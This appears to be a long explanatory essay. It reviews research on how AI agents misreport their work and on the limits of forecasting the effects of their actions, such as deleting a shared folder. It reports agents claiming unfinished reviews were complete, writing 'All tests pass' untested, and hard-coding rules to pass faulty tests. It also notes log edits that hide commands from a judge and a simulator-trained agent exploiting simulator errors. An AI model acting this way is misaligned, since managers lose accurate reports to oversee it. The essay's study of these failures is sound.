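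More thorough work didn't make reports on incomplete reviews more honest. In a further 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or forbade six models to delegate parts of the review to other agents. Delegation raised the average share of files opened from 86.9% to 97.3%. Misleading reports fell from 46% to 30.5% of all runs because fewer reviews were incomplete. But among the incomplete reviews, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

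These rates come from long, tedious tasks. Smyth and colleagues enlarged the file collections partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaiming, so the rates should not be applied to every job. They are more relevant to a clean-up of several hundred old folders, which is also long and tedious.

### Why other studies find lower rates

Yang and colleagues took 435 reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of real sessions between software developers and coding agents, and compared each report with the record of what the agent had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim about the agent's work in 162 reports (37.2%).

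They separately analysed 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69%, the agent overstated its success, for example by saying a change was done when it had gone to the wrong place. In 13%, it misreported an observation, such as a count. Another 12% gave a faulty technical explanation, and 8% applied evidence to the wrong thing, as when an agent reported that a new version was healthy based on a test of the old one. (Some claims fit more than one category.) About one in six claims treated a real edit or a limited test as proof of something it didn't establish, the same mistake as treating 90 clean days as proof that nobody uses the folder.

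*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, found what looks like a far lower rate, with severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own work. Yang and colleagues also used SWE-chat, so the difference between 37.2% and 1.8% probably comes mostly from what the researchers counted. Yang and colleagues counted a session if it contained even one unsupported claim of any importance. Transluce counted only cases that were flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live, and had a second model challenge every case that a first model had marked severe.

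*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes an agent that listed a new menu link under "Verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent could not see it. Under Transluce's rules, this is overselling but not severe, because the user could check the link at a glance. An assistant that reported untested backups as working just before a permanent deletion would be making much the same kind of claim, with much worse consequences.

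The rate also depends on the setting, as Transluce found very different rates in the two sets of sessions despite applying the same rules to both. The 1.8% may be too low, because its team found omissions harder to catch than false statements. A judge has to read the whole record to notice that something is missing.

The 80.4% from OverclaimBench is a share of incomplete reviews only. Of all runs, 54.6% were misleading and 35.9% contained an explicit false claim of completeness. The 35.9% is close to the 37.2% from real reports, but this means little because OverclaimBench tested whether an agent was truthful about a single matter on five difficult tasks, while the other study covered any unfaithful claim in a report on any task.

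None of these figures is the rate for office assistants that delete folders. The 37.2% is the better reason not to take every sentence of a report at face value, while the 1.8% is closer to the chance that a session includes a serious deception.

The lowest figure comes from a pilot study in Ghosh (2026), *Truthgate*. Ghosh gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, programming tasks with contradictory tests, so that no correct solution could pass them all. The model never hid a failure: in 23 of 36 runs it reported that it had not finished, and in the other 13 it reported that it had finished but disclosed the problem.

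The pilot found no hidden failures, but 36 runs may be too few to detect rare ones. A model that hid failures 8% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of hiding none in 36 runs (0.92³⁶ ≈ 0.05). At a rate of 1.8%, that chance would be about one half. The pilot is good evidence against frequent concealment by this model on tasks with one obvious contradiction, but it can't rule out concealment as rare as Transluce's severe cases.

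### What a summary leaves out

Agents leave most of their actions out of their final reports. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) also studied SWE-chat. The typical session had 59 actions and a final report with four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. When another model tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone, it scored about 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

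A summary has to be short, so the low coverage is not a fault in itself. The manager wants only the few gaps that could change the decision, not a list of 59 actions. But summaries rarely include those gaps either. Only 5.3% of the claims were about something the agent had not done, and this includes statements such as "I did not modify the config", which reassure the reader without disclosing a gap.

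The study also illustrates how hard it is to judge truthfulness automatically. A language model rated 35.3% of the claims as unsupported, but its ratings agreed poorly with human judgements and tended to favour the agent. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from that figure. In one case they checked by hand, an agent wrote "All tests pass" without having run any tests.

Agents can often supply the missing information if asked. Ghosh then gave three Claude models impossible tasks. In 55 runs, the models passed by writing a special rule to satisfy the faulty test. They mentioned the rule without being asked in only two of those runs, and mostly wrote nothing to the user. When asked for a final report, they disclosed the rule in all 55.

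In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap on 37 programming tasks. When they asked the agents directly about the work, such as what had failed or what risks remained, the agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly. A reader who had only the agents' reports answered 52.0% correctly. One agent had noticed that changing a password could cause a server error on some websites, but its reports didn't convey this.

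More than half of the missing information concerned things that the reports mentioned too vaguely to be useful. Adding the evidence behind a missing point helped readers answer the questions, but only mentioning the point didn't. So if the manager needs to know whether anybody has restored a file from the backups, "I looked at the backups" could be no more useful than saying nothing.

It helps if the manager asks, but Xu and colleagues wrote their questions with the help of the full record, so they knew what to ask about. The OverclaimBench agents were also asked to explain their scope, and most of those with incomplete reviews still misled the user. The difference may be that a special rule is something the agent did, so the conversation contains a trace of it. An unopened file leaves no trace, so to report it, the agent has to compare what it did with everything it should have done.

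### Gap lists from the model and from the log

A program can make that comparison without relying on the agent's account. Smyth and colleagues removed from the full list of files every file whose contents had appeared in the agent's tool results. This left a list of unopened files, produced without any model's judgement. In the storage case, the same method could show that the assistant searched the access logs for 80 of the 100 folders, opened no documents, and never tried to restore a file.

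The method needs a complete log. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes one that holds the prompts, the agent's reasoning and replies, and every use of a tool with its results. The log also has to be out of the agent's reach. Ghosh kept a signed copy outside the agent's workspace, and showed with a scripted example that editing the agent's own copy could hide two commands from an automatic judge. (In a pilot of 40 runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 never tried this.)

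Raw logs are too long for most principals to read, and they may contain secrets. In *Soei*, Khan (2026) processed 45 real sessions with a prototype that separates an agent's claim of completion from the proof. The sessions contained 20,577 tool calls, or about 457 per session, and 16 of the sessions included what looked like passwords or access keys. Principals therefore need a short list drawn from the log.

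Such a list is reliable about a narrow range of facts. An agent may open a file without reading most of it. In 17.8% of the OverclaimBench runs in which the agent opened every file, it received less than half of the text. As the faulty proof showed, an agent can also receive text without checking it.

An AI system can list what it hasn't checked only if it knows what there was to check. In a review task, the user has named the files, but shared storage contains no list of the people who might depend on a folder. A log shows which files the assistant opened, but it can't show that nobody asked whether a court had ordered the company to keep its records. The assistant or the manager has to think of that question, or a checklist written in advance has to include it.

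The advantage of a list written by the model is that it can include questions as well as files, and explain why a question matters for this folder. But the assistant may present a question as answered when it is not. It is sensible to have the model propose the questions and to use the log to establish which ones the assistant investigated.

Software can also compare a report with the log claim by claim. Yang and colleagues built a detector that does this using GPT-6 Astra and their catalogue of common errors. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in real reports, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same model was simply asked to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of those it flagged were unfaithful. The detector checks only the claims an agent makes, so it would pass a report that made no false claims but left out the finance team.

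### Reports after the work and disclosure before it

Most of these studies examine what an agent reports when it has finished, but the office manager needs the information before the deletion. The findings on overclaiming still apply directly to a statement like "I tested the backups", which reports past work even if the assistant makes it while asking for approval. They are much less relevant to whether the assistant will raise a question it has not investigated.

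The pressures may differ too. An admission could be easier to make before a job, when it may only mean another check, than at the end, when it means the work is incomplete. But an agent trying to start the task could have a reason to leave out anything that might delay approval. Reports written after the job can't show which effect is stronger.

*Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence from customer-service agents using models from GPT-4o to GPT-5. In one conversation, a customer wanted to cancel a single item from an order, but the system could cancel only the whole order. One agent explained this, so the customer could choose to keep the order. Another agent, which had to write private notes before each step, did not mention the restriction, and the customer agreed to the cancellation. Across the study, agents made to think more did not reliably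 tell users more.

Zhao and colleagues tested something closer to the storage case. In one of their tasks, the user asked the agent to delete a folder and said it was empty, but the folder's record showed one item. The 27 earlier models that usually acted when such a claim was true acted on a false claim 28% of the time on average. When the user made no claim, they acted in 67% of runs despite the same record. Stating the assumption seems to have given the agents something to check. The newest models never acted on a false claim.

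Zhao and colleagues propose that an agent may act only if, for every claim the action depends on, it has confirmed the claim, has the user's answer, or discloses the doubt while the user can still undo the action. If the company's recycle bin keeps files for 30 days, the assistant could move the folder there and then tell the manager that nobody had asked finance. If it deleted the folder permanently, that message would come too late for the manager to recover the files.

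Agents do not reliably use that opportunity. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier models a way to undo their actions, models that had previously held back acted more often. Twelve of the 13 acted in cases where the search had counted a second matching record. Eleven of those 12 told the user about the second record in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

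## Effects the system cannot predict

Some questions stay open even after a thorough check. The assistant could read every log, email every department and still not know how the staff will react to the deletion. But if it writes "I cannot predict how people will react", the manager can't tell whether the reaction is hard to predict or the assistant never looked into it.

When an assistant says it cannot predict an effect, it may only mean that it has not done so. For example, it may not know whether the storage provider charges a fee for early deletion. The manager should then have it check the price list, which would take a minute. The assistant may also mean that it cannot predict the effect yet, because present models are too weak or nobody has collected the data, in which case waiting might help. Or it may mean that no forecaster, however capable, could predict the effect from anything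 available before the action. The manager then has to decide without a forecast or choose an action whose effects are easier to foresee.

An effect can seem unpredictable when the system simply hasn't read the information needed to predict it. In *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict what an action would change in business software that runs each company's own automatic rules. They scored each model by the number of changes that appeared in both the prediction and the real record, as a percentage of those that appeared in either. GPT-5 scored 9.8 without the rules, 32.1 when it could look them up, and 41.8 when given the relevant rules. Three other leading models had similar scores.

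An agent that scored 10 might have called the effects of its action unpredictable, even though reading the rules would have tripled its score. The gap between 41.8 and 100 mostly reflects effects the models cannot yet predict, since they had the rules but failed to work out the results. A few outcomes could not be predicted from the rules alone. When several rules conflicted, the result also depended on the order in which the software ran them, which its settings did not fully reveal. A trial on a copy of the system could still have shown the result.

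### Sources of unpredictability

Some outcomes depend on differences too small to measure. If the clean-up and the nightly backup both start at 2 a.m., whether the backup copies a file before the clean-up deletes it may depend on a few milliseconds. In a system where errors double at every step, an uncertainty of one part in a million grows as large as the quantity itself after 20 steps, and measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten steps. The assistant can avoid the problem more simply by starting the clean-up after the backup has finished.

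Other outcomes depend on computations with no known shortcut. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. If the assistant writes a script to find duplicate files, it may have to run the script to learn whether the search will finish by morning. Many individual programs are still easy to predict. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to predict the output of machine-learning programs without running them. The model predicted every syntax error, because such errors are visible in the program's text. It did worst on programs that ran out of time, since it had to estimate running time from the size of the model being trained, the amount of data and the number of training rounds.

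A system can fail to predict an effect because it depends on facts that already exist but are hidden from the system. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from business software. An agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee with high enough security clearance for both. An automatic rule lowers the clearance of anyone who holds more than three items, and another rule then removes any equipment the lower clearance doesn't cover. The agent sees only messages that its assignments succeeded.

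Gupta and colleagues gave agents 50 long tasks in this software. When the agents saw only success messages, Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished 4% of the tasks without breaking a constraint, and GPT-5.1 finished 2%. When they could also see a record of every change in the database, those figures rose to 30% and 14%. Missing information therefore explained some of the failures, but most attempts failed even with the record. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) points out that a tool's reply can also leave out effects that come later or appear in other records. For example, the storage system will confirm the deletion at once, but the accountants may not notice that the spreadsheet is missing until January.

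People are hard to predict partly because they react to the assistant's actions and forecasts. For example, if the assistant says that nobody will open a folder before Friday, an employee who reads this may open it to see what is inside, which would make the forecast wrong.

A public forecast can still come true if it allows for people's reaction to it. Suppose 10% of staff would make private copies whatever the assistant announced, and each percentage point in the announced figure leads another 0.5% of staff to do so. If the assistant announces 10%, then 15% will make copies, but if it announces 20%, exactly 20% will. Finding that figure requires knowing how strongly people respond to announcements. Some events can't be forecast correctly to the people involved. If an employee always does the opposite of what the assistant tells her she will do, it can't correctly tell her whether she will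 make a copy.

### Cluelessness about the long run

These difficulties grow the further ahead a system forecasts. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that they undermine consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends on its consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* summarize his argument. Many important actions affect which people come to exist, for example by changing when a couple conceives a child. The effects of such actions spread through later history in ways that nobody can trace. Many apparently trivial actions help to cause these important ones, so the trivial actions have untraceable effects too. If so, the foreseeable consequences of an action are a tiny part of the total, and a consequentialist has almost no idea which actions are right.

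Even deleting a folder could have effects that the system cannot predict. An accountant who stays late to rebuild a lost spreadsheet may miss a party and never meet the person they would have married. Different children may then be born and have children and grandchildren of their own, so there is no obvious reason for the effects to fade. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves accepts that most consequences are unpredictable, but she uses a distinction between simple and complex cases to argue that this does not always matter.

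In a simple case, the decision-maker has no more reason to expect a distant consequence from one action than from the other. Deleting the folder might lead to the birth of a future dictator, but so might keeping it. If the decision-maker treats the two as equally likely, the possibility drops out of the comparison. The expected difference between deleting and keeping is

D + Σ [P(C | delete) − P(C | keep)] × v(C),

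where D is the foreseeable difference, C stands for each possible distant consequence, and v(C) is its value. When every C is equally likely either way, the sum is zero and only D remains. The actual effects may still be enormous, but they give no reason to prefer either action.

Complex cases lack this symmetry. Deletion might teach the staff to file documents more carefully, or it might drive them to keep private copies. These effects have different causes, and there is no reason to expect them to be the same size. Suppose the deletion saves $300, better filing would be worth between $0 and $1,000, and private copies would cost between $0 and $1,500. The total could then range from a loss of $1,200 to a gain of $1,300. Assuming the two reactions cancel out would give a gain of $300, which no evidence supports.

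Philosophers disagree about where to draw the line, or whether there is one. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. One difficulty is that a case may look simple only because nobody has yet thought of a reason why one action would make the consequence likelier. In lecture slides, Greaves argues that cluelessness is just as serious a problem for plausible moral theories other than consequentialism, since they also give some weight to consequences.

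The distinction is useful for an office assistant even if it is not exact. The assistant doesn't need to warn the manager about every disaster that might follow a deletion, because most of them could just as easily happen if the manager kept the folder. But it should mention the staff's reaction, because it can explain how the deletion would cause that reaction.

### How errors compound

Even a forecast covering only a few days may depend on a long series of predictions. If each prediction has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 in a series are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With a 99% chance for each, it is about 82%. To have a 90% chance of getting all 20 right, the assistant would need about 99.5% accuracy on each.

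The 36% figure assumes that errors are independent, but often they are not. If one false belief about the company causes all of them, they occur together, and the chance of a flawless forecast can be as high as 95%. If no two errors ever occur in the same forecast, the chance can be zero, because twenty 5% chances add up to 100%.

The calculation also treats every error as if it ruined the forecast. *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) reports an audit that tests this assumption. The audit used WebShop, a test environment where an agent searches a catalogue and tries to buy an item that meets a customer's requirements. The researchers took the actions an agent had made in a language model's simulation of the shop and repeated them in the real program. The real pages offered different options from the simulated ones in 456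 of 512 runs (89%), but whether the agent had bought a suitable item changed in only 11 runs (2%).

Most of the visible errors therefore made no difference to the result. If only one error in ten matters, a forecast with 95% accuracy per step has about a 90% chance of reaching the right outcome after 20 independent steps, compared with 36% if every error matters. A forecast can get many details wrong and still be good enough for a decision.

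The audit's 2% looks better than it should. The simulator had given no final score in 194 of the runs, and the researchers counted these as failures. But even if all 11 changes were among the other 318 runs, the rate would be only 3.5%. Mao and colleagues also replayed 9,216 new runs on different tasks, using agents at several stages of training. The simulator got between 4.4% and 14.0% of those outcomes wrong, depending on the agent, though they warn against comparing these rates directly with the audit's. More importantly for the storage case, the audit measured only one outcome. A wrong belief about who uses a folder may matter for months, unlike a wrong option on a simulated page, which has no effect once the purchase is over.

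Errors become more dangerous when an agent can choose among predicted outcomes. In the same experiments, an agent trained entirely inside the simulator, which rewarded it for purchases that the simulator counted as successful. Between the 30th and 75th rounds of training, the number of purchases that succeeded in the simulator but failed in reality rose from 37 to 131 per 1,024 runs. The opposite error stayed between 8 and 12. The training had apparently taught the agent to exploit the simulator's mistakes. An assistant that imagines ten clean-up plans and picks the one with the best forecast runs a similar risk, since that plan may look best only because its forecast contains the most favourable error. (Simulators don't always err on the optimistic side. In a household game that Mao and colleagues also tested, false failures outnumbered false successes by 97 to 45.)

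Checking a system's current state between predictions can slow the build-up of errors. Nair and colleagues had models predict the results of one to five actions in a row, and accuracy generally fell as the sequence got longer. Models that could consult the live system before each prediction were more accurate at every length than models that relied on their own earlier predictions. This suggests that the assistant should forecast a long clean-up a few folders at a time, checking the results as it goes.

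### How well models predict the results of actions

Models' accuracy depends heavily on the kind of environment. *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the June 2026 study in which a specially trained model narrowly beat GPT-5.4, used a test called AgentWorldBench, with 2,170 predictions in seven environments. The best scores were:

| What the model had to predict | Best score out of 100 | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | 70.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
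| Replies from software tools | 70.1 | GPT-5.4 |
| Software engineering | 68.5 | Qwen-AgentWorld |
| Android phone | 61.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Command-line terminal | 59.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Websites | 54.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Web search | 37.8 | Qwen-AgentWorld |

Web search came last by a wide margin, which the Qwen Team attributes to the web's constantly changing content. A model can't deduce what somebody published this morning, even if it has learned how a search page looks.

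The judging models gave their highest marks for format and consistency and their lowest for factual correctness. A predicted result is therefore more likely to look real than to be accurate. In the storage case, the assistant may convincingly describe how the system will respond to the deletion command but be wrong about what the folder contains, so a realistic description should not make the manager more confident in the forecast.

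The reliability of a forecast depends on how far ahead it reaches as well as on its subject. *WMLLM*, a September 2026 paper on training agents to predict results before they act, summarizes earlier tests as showing that language models can predict well over short horizons but remain less reliable over long ones unless they have additional structure or training. *WMLLM* makes prediction errors part of the training signal, so that an agent has to learn to forecast the effects of its proposals.

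Specialised training can greatly improve accuracy. Ko and colleagues trained their model, released in October 2026, on about 497,000 past program runs. On 1,700 new programs, its predicted output matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best of the much larger general models they tested. But its accuracy fell to 53.3% on three kinds of task left out of the training.

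The most useful feature of *MLE-World* may be that it runs a program instead of relying on a prediction when the model is unsure. Before predicting the details, the model gives a probability to each type of result, such as a clean run or a particular error. If the highest probability is below a set threshold, the software runs the program. This rule is sensible because more confident predictions matched reality more often. Across five ways of searching for good programs, it cut the time spent on real runs by 30–40% while broadly maintaining the quality of the results. The software also ran any program whose predicted score was the best so far, however confident the model was, which gives some protection against errors that make a program look better than it is.

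As an exception to the rule, the software never ran programs that the model predicted would time out, because those runs would use the most computing time. But the model predicted timeouts less accurately than any other outcome, and its mistaken predictions of them would go uncorrected. The problem is more serious in the storage case. A failed experiment wastes computing time, but an assistant that is unsure what a permanent deletion would affect can't test it by deleting the folder. It needs a reversible substitute, such as making the folder inaccessible for a month and seeing who complains.

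Predicting an action's result is a poor substitute for trying it, and the November 2026 study by Chen and Chen suggests why. In their household game, a choice usually depended on whether an action would work at all. When the two larger models correctly predicted that an action would fail, they had already ranked it last about four fifths of the time, so the prediction seldom added new information. The smallest model, however, improved by 5 percentage points when it read predictions written by one of the larger models. A forecast seems to help when it adds knowledge the agent lacks.

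Agents do not reliably use the tools available to them for predicting the effects of their actions. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine models the option of trying an action in a simulator first. In the games and robot tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were correct. Some models used simulation in fewer than 1% of cases, and most models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average in these tasks when a simulator was available. Within the GPT family, larger models used it less often than smaller ones.

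The exact rates in that January 2026 study are probably out of date, because its models, including GPT-5 and Llama 4, are well behind the current ones. But it also found that the agents had trouble deciding when to simulate, what to ask and how to use the answer, which more accurate simulators would not fix. In *MLE-World*, a fixed rule in the surrounding software determined when to run a real test. An office could likewise require a trial before any permanent deletion, whether or not the assistant requests one.

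### Grounds for calling an effect unpredictable

"This cannot be predicted" is a stronger claim than "I don't know". It means that no available method could predict the effect, so the assistant needs evidence for it, as it would for a forecast.

An assistant that says it cannot predict an effect should be able to name the particular obstacle, for instance that two automatic rules conflict and nothing in the settings shows which one runs first. A general remark that people are complicated or that software is unpredictable is not enough, since most companies can predict roughly how many employees will be off sick next month, and most scripts finish when their authors expect. The assistant should also have read the relevant information and tried to make the forecast. Otherwise it may simply lack information, like the models that scored 10 because nobody had shown them the rules.

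Repeated trials also provide evidence of whether an outcome is predictable. If the assistant runs the clean-up several times on identical copies of the storage system and gets different results, the outcome depends on something the assistant isn't controlling, perhaps the timing of the backup. Identical results are weaker evidence that the outcome is predictable, since ten runs would miss a one-in-ten event about 35% of the time.

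A record of past forecasts can show that an effect is unpredictable for now. If earlier attempts to predict which departments would object to a clean-up did no better than chance, the assistant has good reason not to offer another forecast. But the record covers only the methods somebody tried, so it can't show that prediction is impossible in principle. Showing that usually takes a proof, such as the one by Zhao and colleagues about situations that look identical to an agent, though even that proof doesn't rule out asking someone.

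A claim that an effect is unpredictable should cover no more than the evidence supports. The assistant may not know who will ask for a file back but know that about one in fifty earlier deletions led to such a request. It may be unable to predict the staff's reaction over a year but have a good idea of the first week. If it calls the whole reaction unpredictable, it withholds forecasts that the manager could use.

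No single outcome can disprove the claim that an effect cannot be predicted, so forecasters are tempted to make it unless someone rewards them for correctly recognising which questions they can't answer. A forecast that nobody will complain is wrong as soon as somebody does, but "the reaction cannot be predicted" is compatible with any reaction. A manager can test the claim by asking the AI assistant what it tried. The assistant might reply that it read the complaints from last year's file clean-up, that two department heads gave opposite answers, and that a one-month trial on a single folder would be more informative than further reading. If it made no such attempt, it should say only that it has not predicted the reaction.

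## Unfamiliar situations and mistaken world models

An assistant can admit that it cannot predict the staff's reaction only if it notices the difficulty. Often it has no sign of one. It produces a forecast easily, but the forecast is wrong because the folder is unlike any it learned about or because the assistant is mistaken about the company.

A case is out-of-distribution if it is unlike the cases the system learned from. A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters describes the real situation correctly. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) defines a model p(·; θ) as correctly specified if the data come from p(·; θ*) for some value θ*.

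An unfamiliar situation and a mistaken world model can occur separately or together. Suppose an assistant predicts storage bills by multiplying gigabytes by a price it learned from folders of up to 10 gigabytes. A folder of 5,000 gigabytes is outside its experience, but if the provider charges the same for every gigabyte, the model and the forecast are both correct. If the provider instead rounds each folder up to the next whole gigabyte, no single price fits even the small folders, so the model is misspecified for familiar cases. The worst combination occurs when a special rate starts at 1,000 gigabytes. The model then fails on the large folder, but the small folders contain no evidence of the mistake because the model fits them all.

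### Accurate predictions without the underlying law

A model can predict a system's behavior almost perfectly and still be wrong about how the system works. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun under Newton's laws. On solar systems the model had not seen, its predictions of the planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation.

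The researchers then trained the model further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The model predicted the forces in our own solar system poorly, although a model that had been using the law to work out orbits should have learned the new task easily. The team then used a program to search for the formula that best described the model's force predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of simulated solar systems. None was Newton's, and three did not include the distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law every time.

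Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had separate rules of thumb for separate tasks. They saw something similar in models of the board game Othello. A model's reconstruction of the board often contained errors but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board, so the model had recovered as much of the board as its training task required.

Strictly, the orbit model may not be misspecified, because some other setting of its parameters might have encoded Newton's law. It was also small, with 109 million parameters. The odd formulas describe its behaviour after the extra training, so they do not prove that it held five laws of gravity from the start. These caveats don't change the practical lesson, because anyone who checked only the orbits would have found nothing wrong. An assistant could likewise be very good at predicting which folders people will open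 next week without any usable model of why they open them. Its record would then be a poor guide to how well it can predict what the accountants will do once a folder is gone.

### How more data can strengthen a false belief

A system usually calculates its uncertainty with the same model that produces the forecast. If that model leaves out the truth, the calculation can only divide probability among wrong answers.

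Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, illustrate this with a fair coin. A Bayesian forecaster considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 40% of the time and that it lands heads 60% of the time, and gives them even odds at the start. Both are wrong, and equally so. After x heads in n tosses, the odds of the 40% hypothesis against the 60% hypothesis are

(0.4 / 0.6)^(2x − n).

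The exponent is the number of heads minus the number of tails. Suppose 1,000 tosses give 506 heads and 494 tails. The exponent is then 12, so the odds are about 130 to 1 in favour of 60%, and the forecaster is more than 99% sure of a false hypothesis. With 494 heads, it would be just as sure of the other false hypothesis.

More tosses make this worse. Chance alone typically produces a surplus of about 32 heads or tails in 1,000 tosses and about 1,000 in a million, and each extra head or tail multiplies the odds by 1.5. The forecaster's probability stays between 1% and 99% in 27.2% of experiments with 1,000 tosses, 8.8% with 10,000 and 0.9% with a million.

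If one hypothesis is closer to the truth, the forecaster eventually favors it, but can be confidently wrong for a long time first. When Yang and Zhu compared the hypotheses 42% and 60%, the worse one, 60%, still received a probability above 99% in 14.8% of experiments with 1,000 tosses. They were interested in evolutionary biology, where Bayesian analyses of DNA routinely give a family tree of species a probability close to 100%. Researchers sometimes get conflicting trees from the same data when they change the assumed model of evolution, each with extremely strong support.

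The storage assistant could make the same mistake with its access logs. Suppose it considers only two possibilities, that nobody uses the folder or that somebody opens it on about one day in ten. In fact the accountants open it once a year, in January. If the assistant starts with even odds, then after 90 days without a read it will put the probability that anybody uses the folder at about 1 in 13,000, because 0.9⁹⁰ is about 0.00008. Each further day without a read lowers that estimate. A read in January would rule out the first possibility, but the assistant would then be certain of the second, which is also false.

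Jewson's review gives the general result that, under standard conditions, a Bayesian's beliefs settle on the parameter value that brings the model closest to the truth, even if that is not very close, and the intervals around it no longer have their stated coverage. More data usually reduces the effect of a bad starting assumption about the parameters, but generally does not fix a misspecified model. In some very large models, the beliefs never settle. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes an earlier proof that a Bayesian can forever give most of the probability to one bad model after another.

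One remedy is to give the data less weight by raising each likelihood to a power w below 1. With w = 0.1, the 506 heads would leave the forecaster 62% sure of the 60% hypothesis. That confidence is much more sensible, but both hypotheses are still false. If w stays fixed, a million tosses would usually make the forecaster nearly certain of one of them again.

A language model does not compute its stated probabilities by Bayes' rule, so these figures do not apply to it directly. But if it compares only the explanations it has generated, strong evidence against one of them can seem to strongly support another.

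### A weather model that never saw the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested how well the AI model FourCastNet forecasts storms stronger than any in its training data. FourCastNet predicts the global atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses each prediction as the input to the next. The full training data covered 1979 to 2015. The researchers made one copy without any sample in which air pressure fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. Stronger storms have lower pressure, so this removed roughly all storms from Category 3 to Category 5, the top of the scale. A second copy kept the strong storms but left out the same number of samples at random. Two more copies each lacked strong storms in only one ocean basin. The researchers trained five models on each of the five data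 sets, 25 in all.

The test used 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hectopascals. Models trained on strong storms forecast the storms' growth fairly well but somewhat underestimated it. Models trained without strong storms forecast pressures that barely went below 980 hectopascals. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in their training data, these models predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, they forecast a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, with no sign that the forecast was inaccurate.

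Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem. The models trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others on global weather, on weaker storms and on the paths of the strongest ones. Rare cases hardly affect an average score, so a good average is weak evidence of accuracy on them.

Models trained without the strong storms of the western Pacific or the North Atlantic could still partly forecast such storms there, apparently because they had seen similar ones elsewhere. Powerful storms outside the tropics did not help, although they remained in the training data and reach equally low pressures. They draw their energy from a different physical process. This makes it hard to say in advance what counts as familiar. A finance folder may resemble a marketing folder in size and age, but if people use it for a different reason, experience with marketing folders may not carry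 over.

FourCastNet is an early model, and AI forecasts of cyclones have improved greatly since. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that a newer model, FGN, predicted storm locations better than Europe's leading physics-based system for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. FGN still tended to underestimate peak winds, and its range of forecasts was imperfectly calibrated. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that another system, WeatherNext Cyclones, which has run live since June 2025, also predicts intensity better than specialised regional models. Its developers trained it on a dedicated cyclone database as well as general weather data. These newer models learned from records that include strong storms, so their success shows that examples help, as the 2025 experiment would suggest, but not that a model can forecast such storms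 without them.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that if all anyone knows about a model is that it was trained to predict and did well in training, it could behave in any way at all on inputs unlike its training data. They add that a language model's training data all comes from the past, so it is unclear how well the model will generalise to the future. In that sense, every forecast of consequences takes the model somewhat beyond its training data.

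### Distance from the training data

One possible warning signal is the distance between a new case and the training data, but it is hard to choose what to measure. The distance is usually computed from the network's internal representations, which capture only what mattered for its original task, so it can miss other differences.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A standard distance measure distinguished the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, because training had not required the classifier to learn what separates a dog from a cat. In larger models, using only the most relevant internal features improved the same measure by more than 10 percentage points on average. But identifying those features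 required examples of the unfamiliar images, and features that helped with one kind of unfamiliar image made detection worse for others.

A model's uncertainty about its answer is not a reliable sign that a situation is unfamiliar, because it measures how hard it is to choose between the known labels rather than whether any of them fits. For example, a classifier trained only on cats and dogs can label an aeroplane "cat" with high confidence, yet have low confidence about an ambiguous picture of an ordinary dog.

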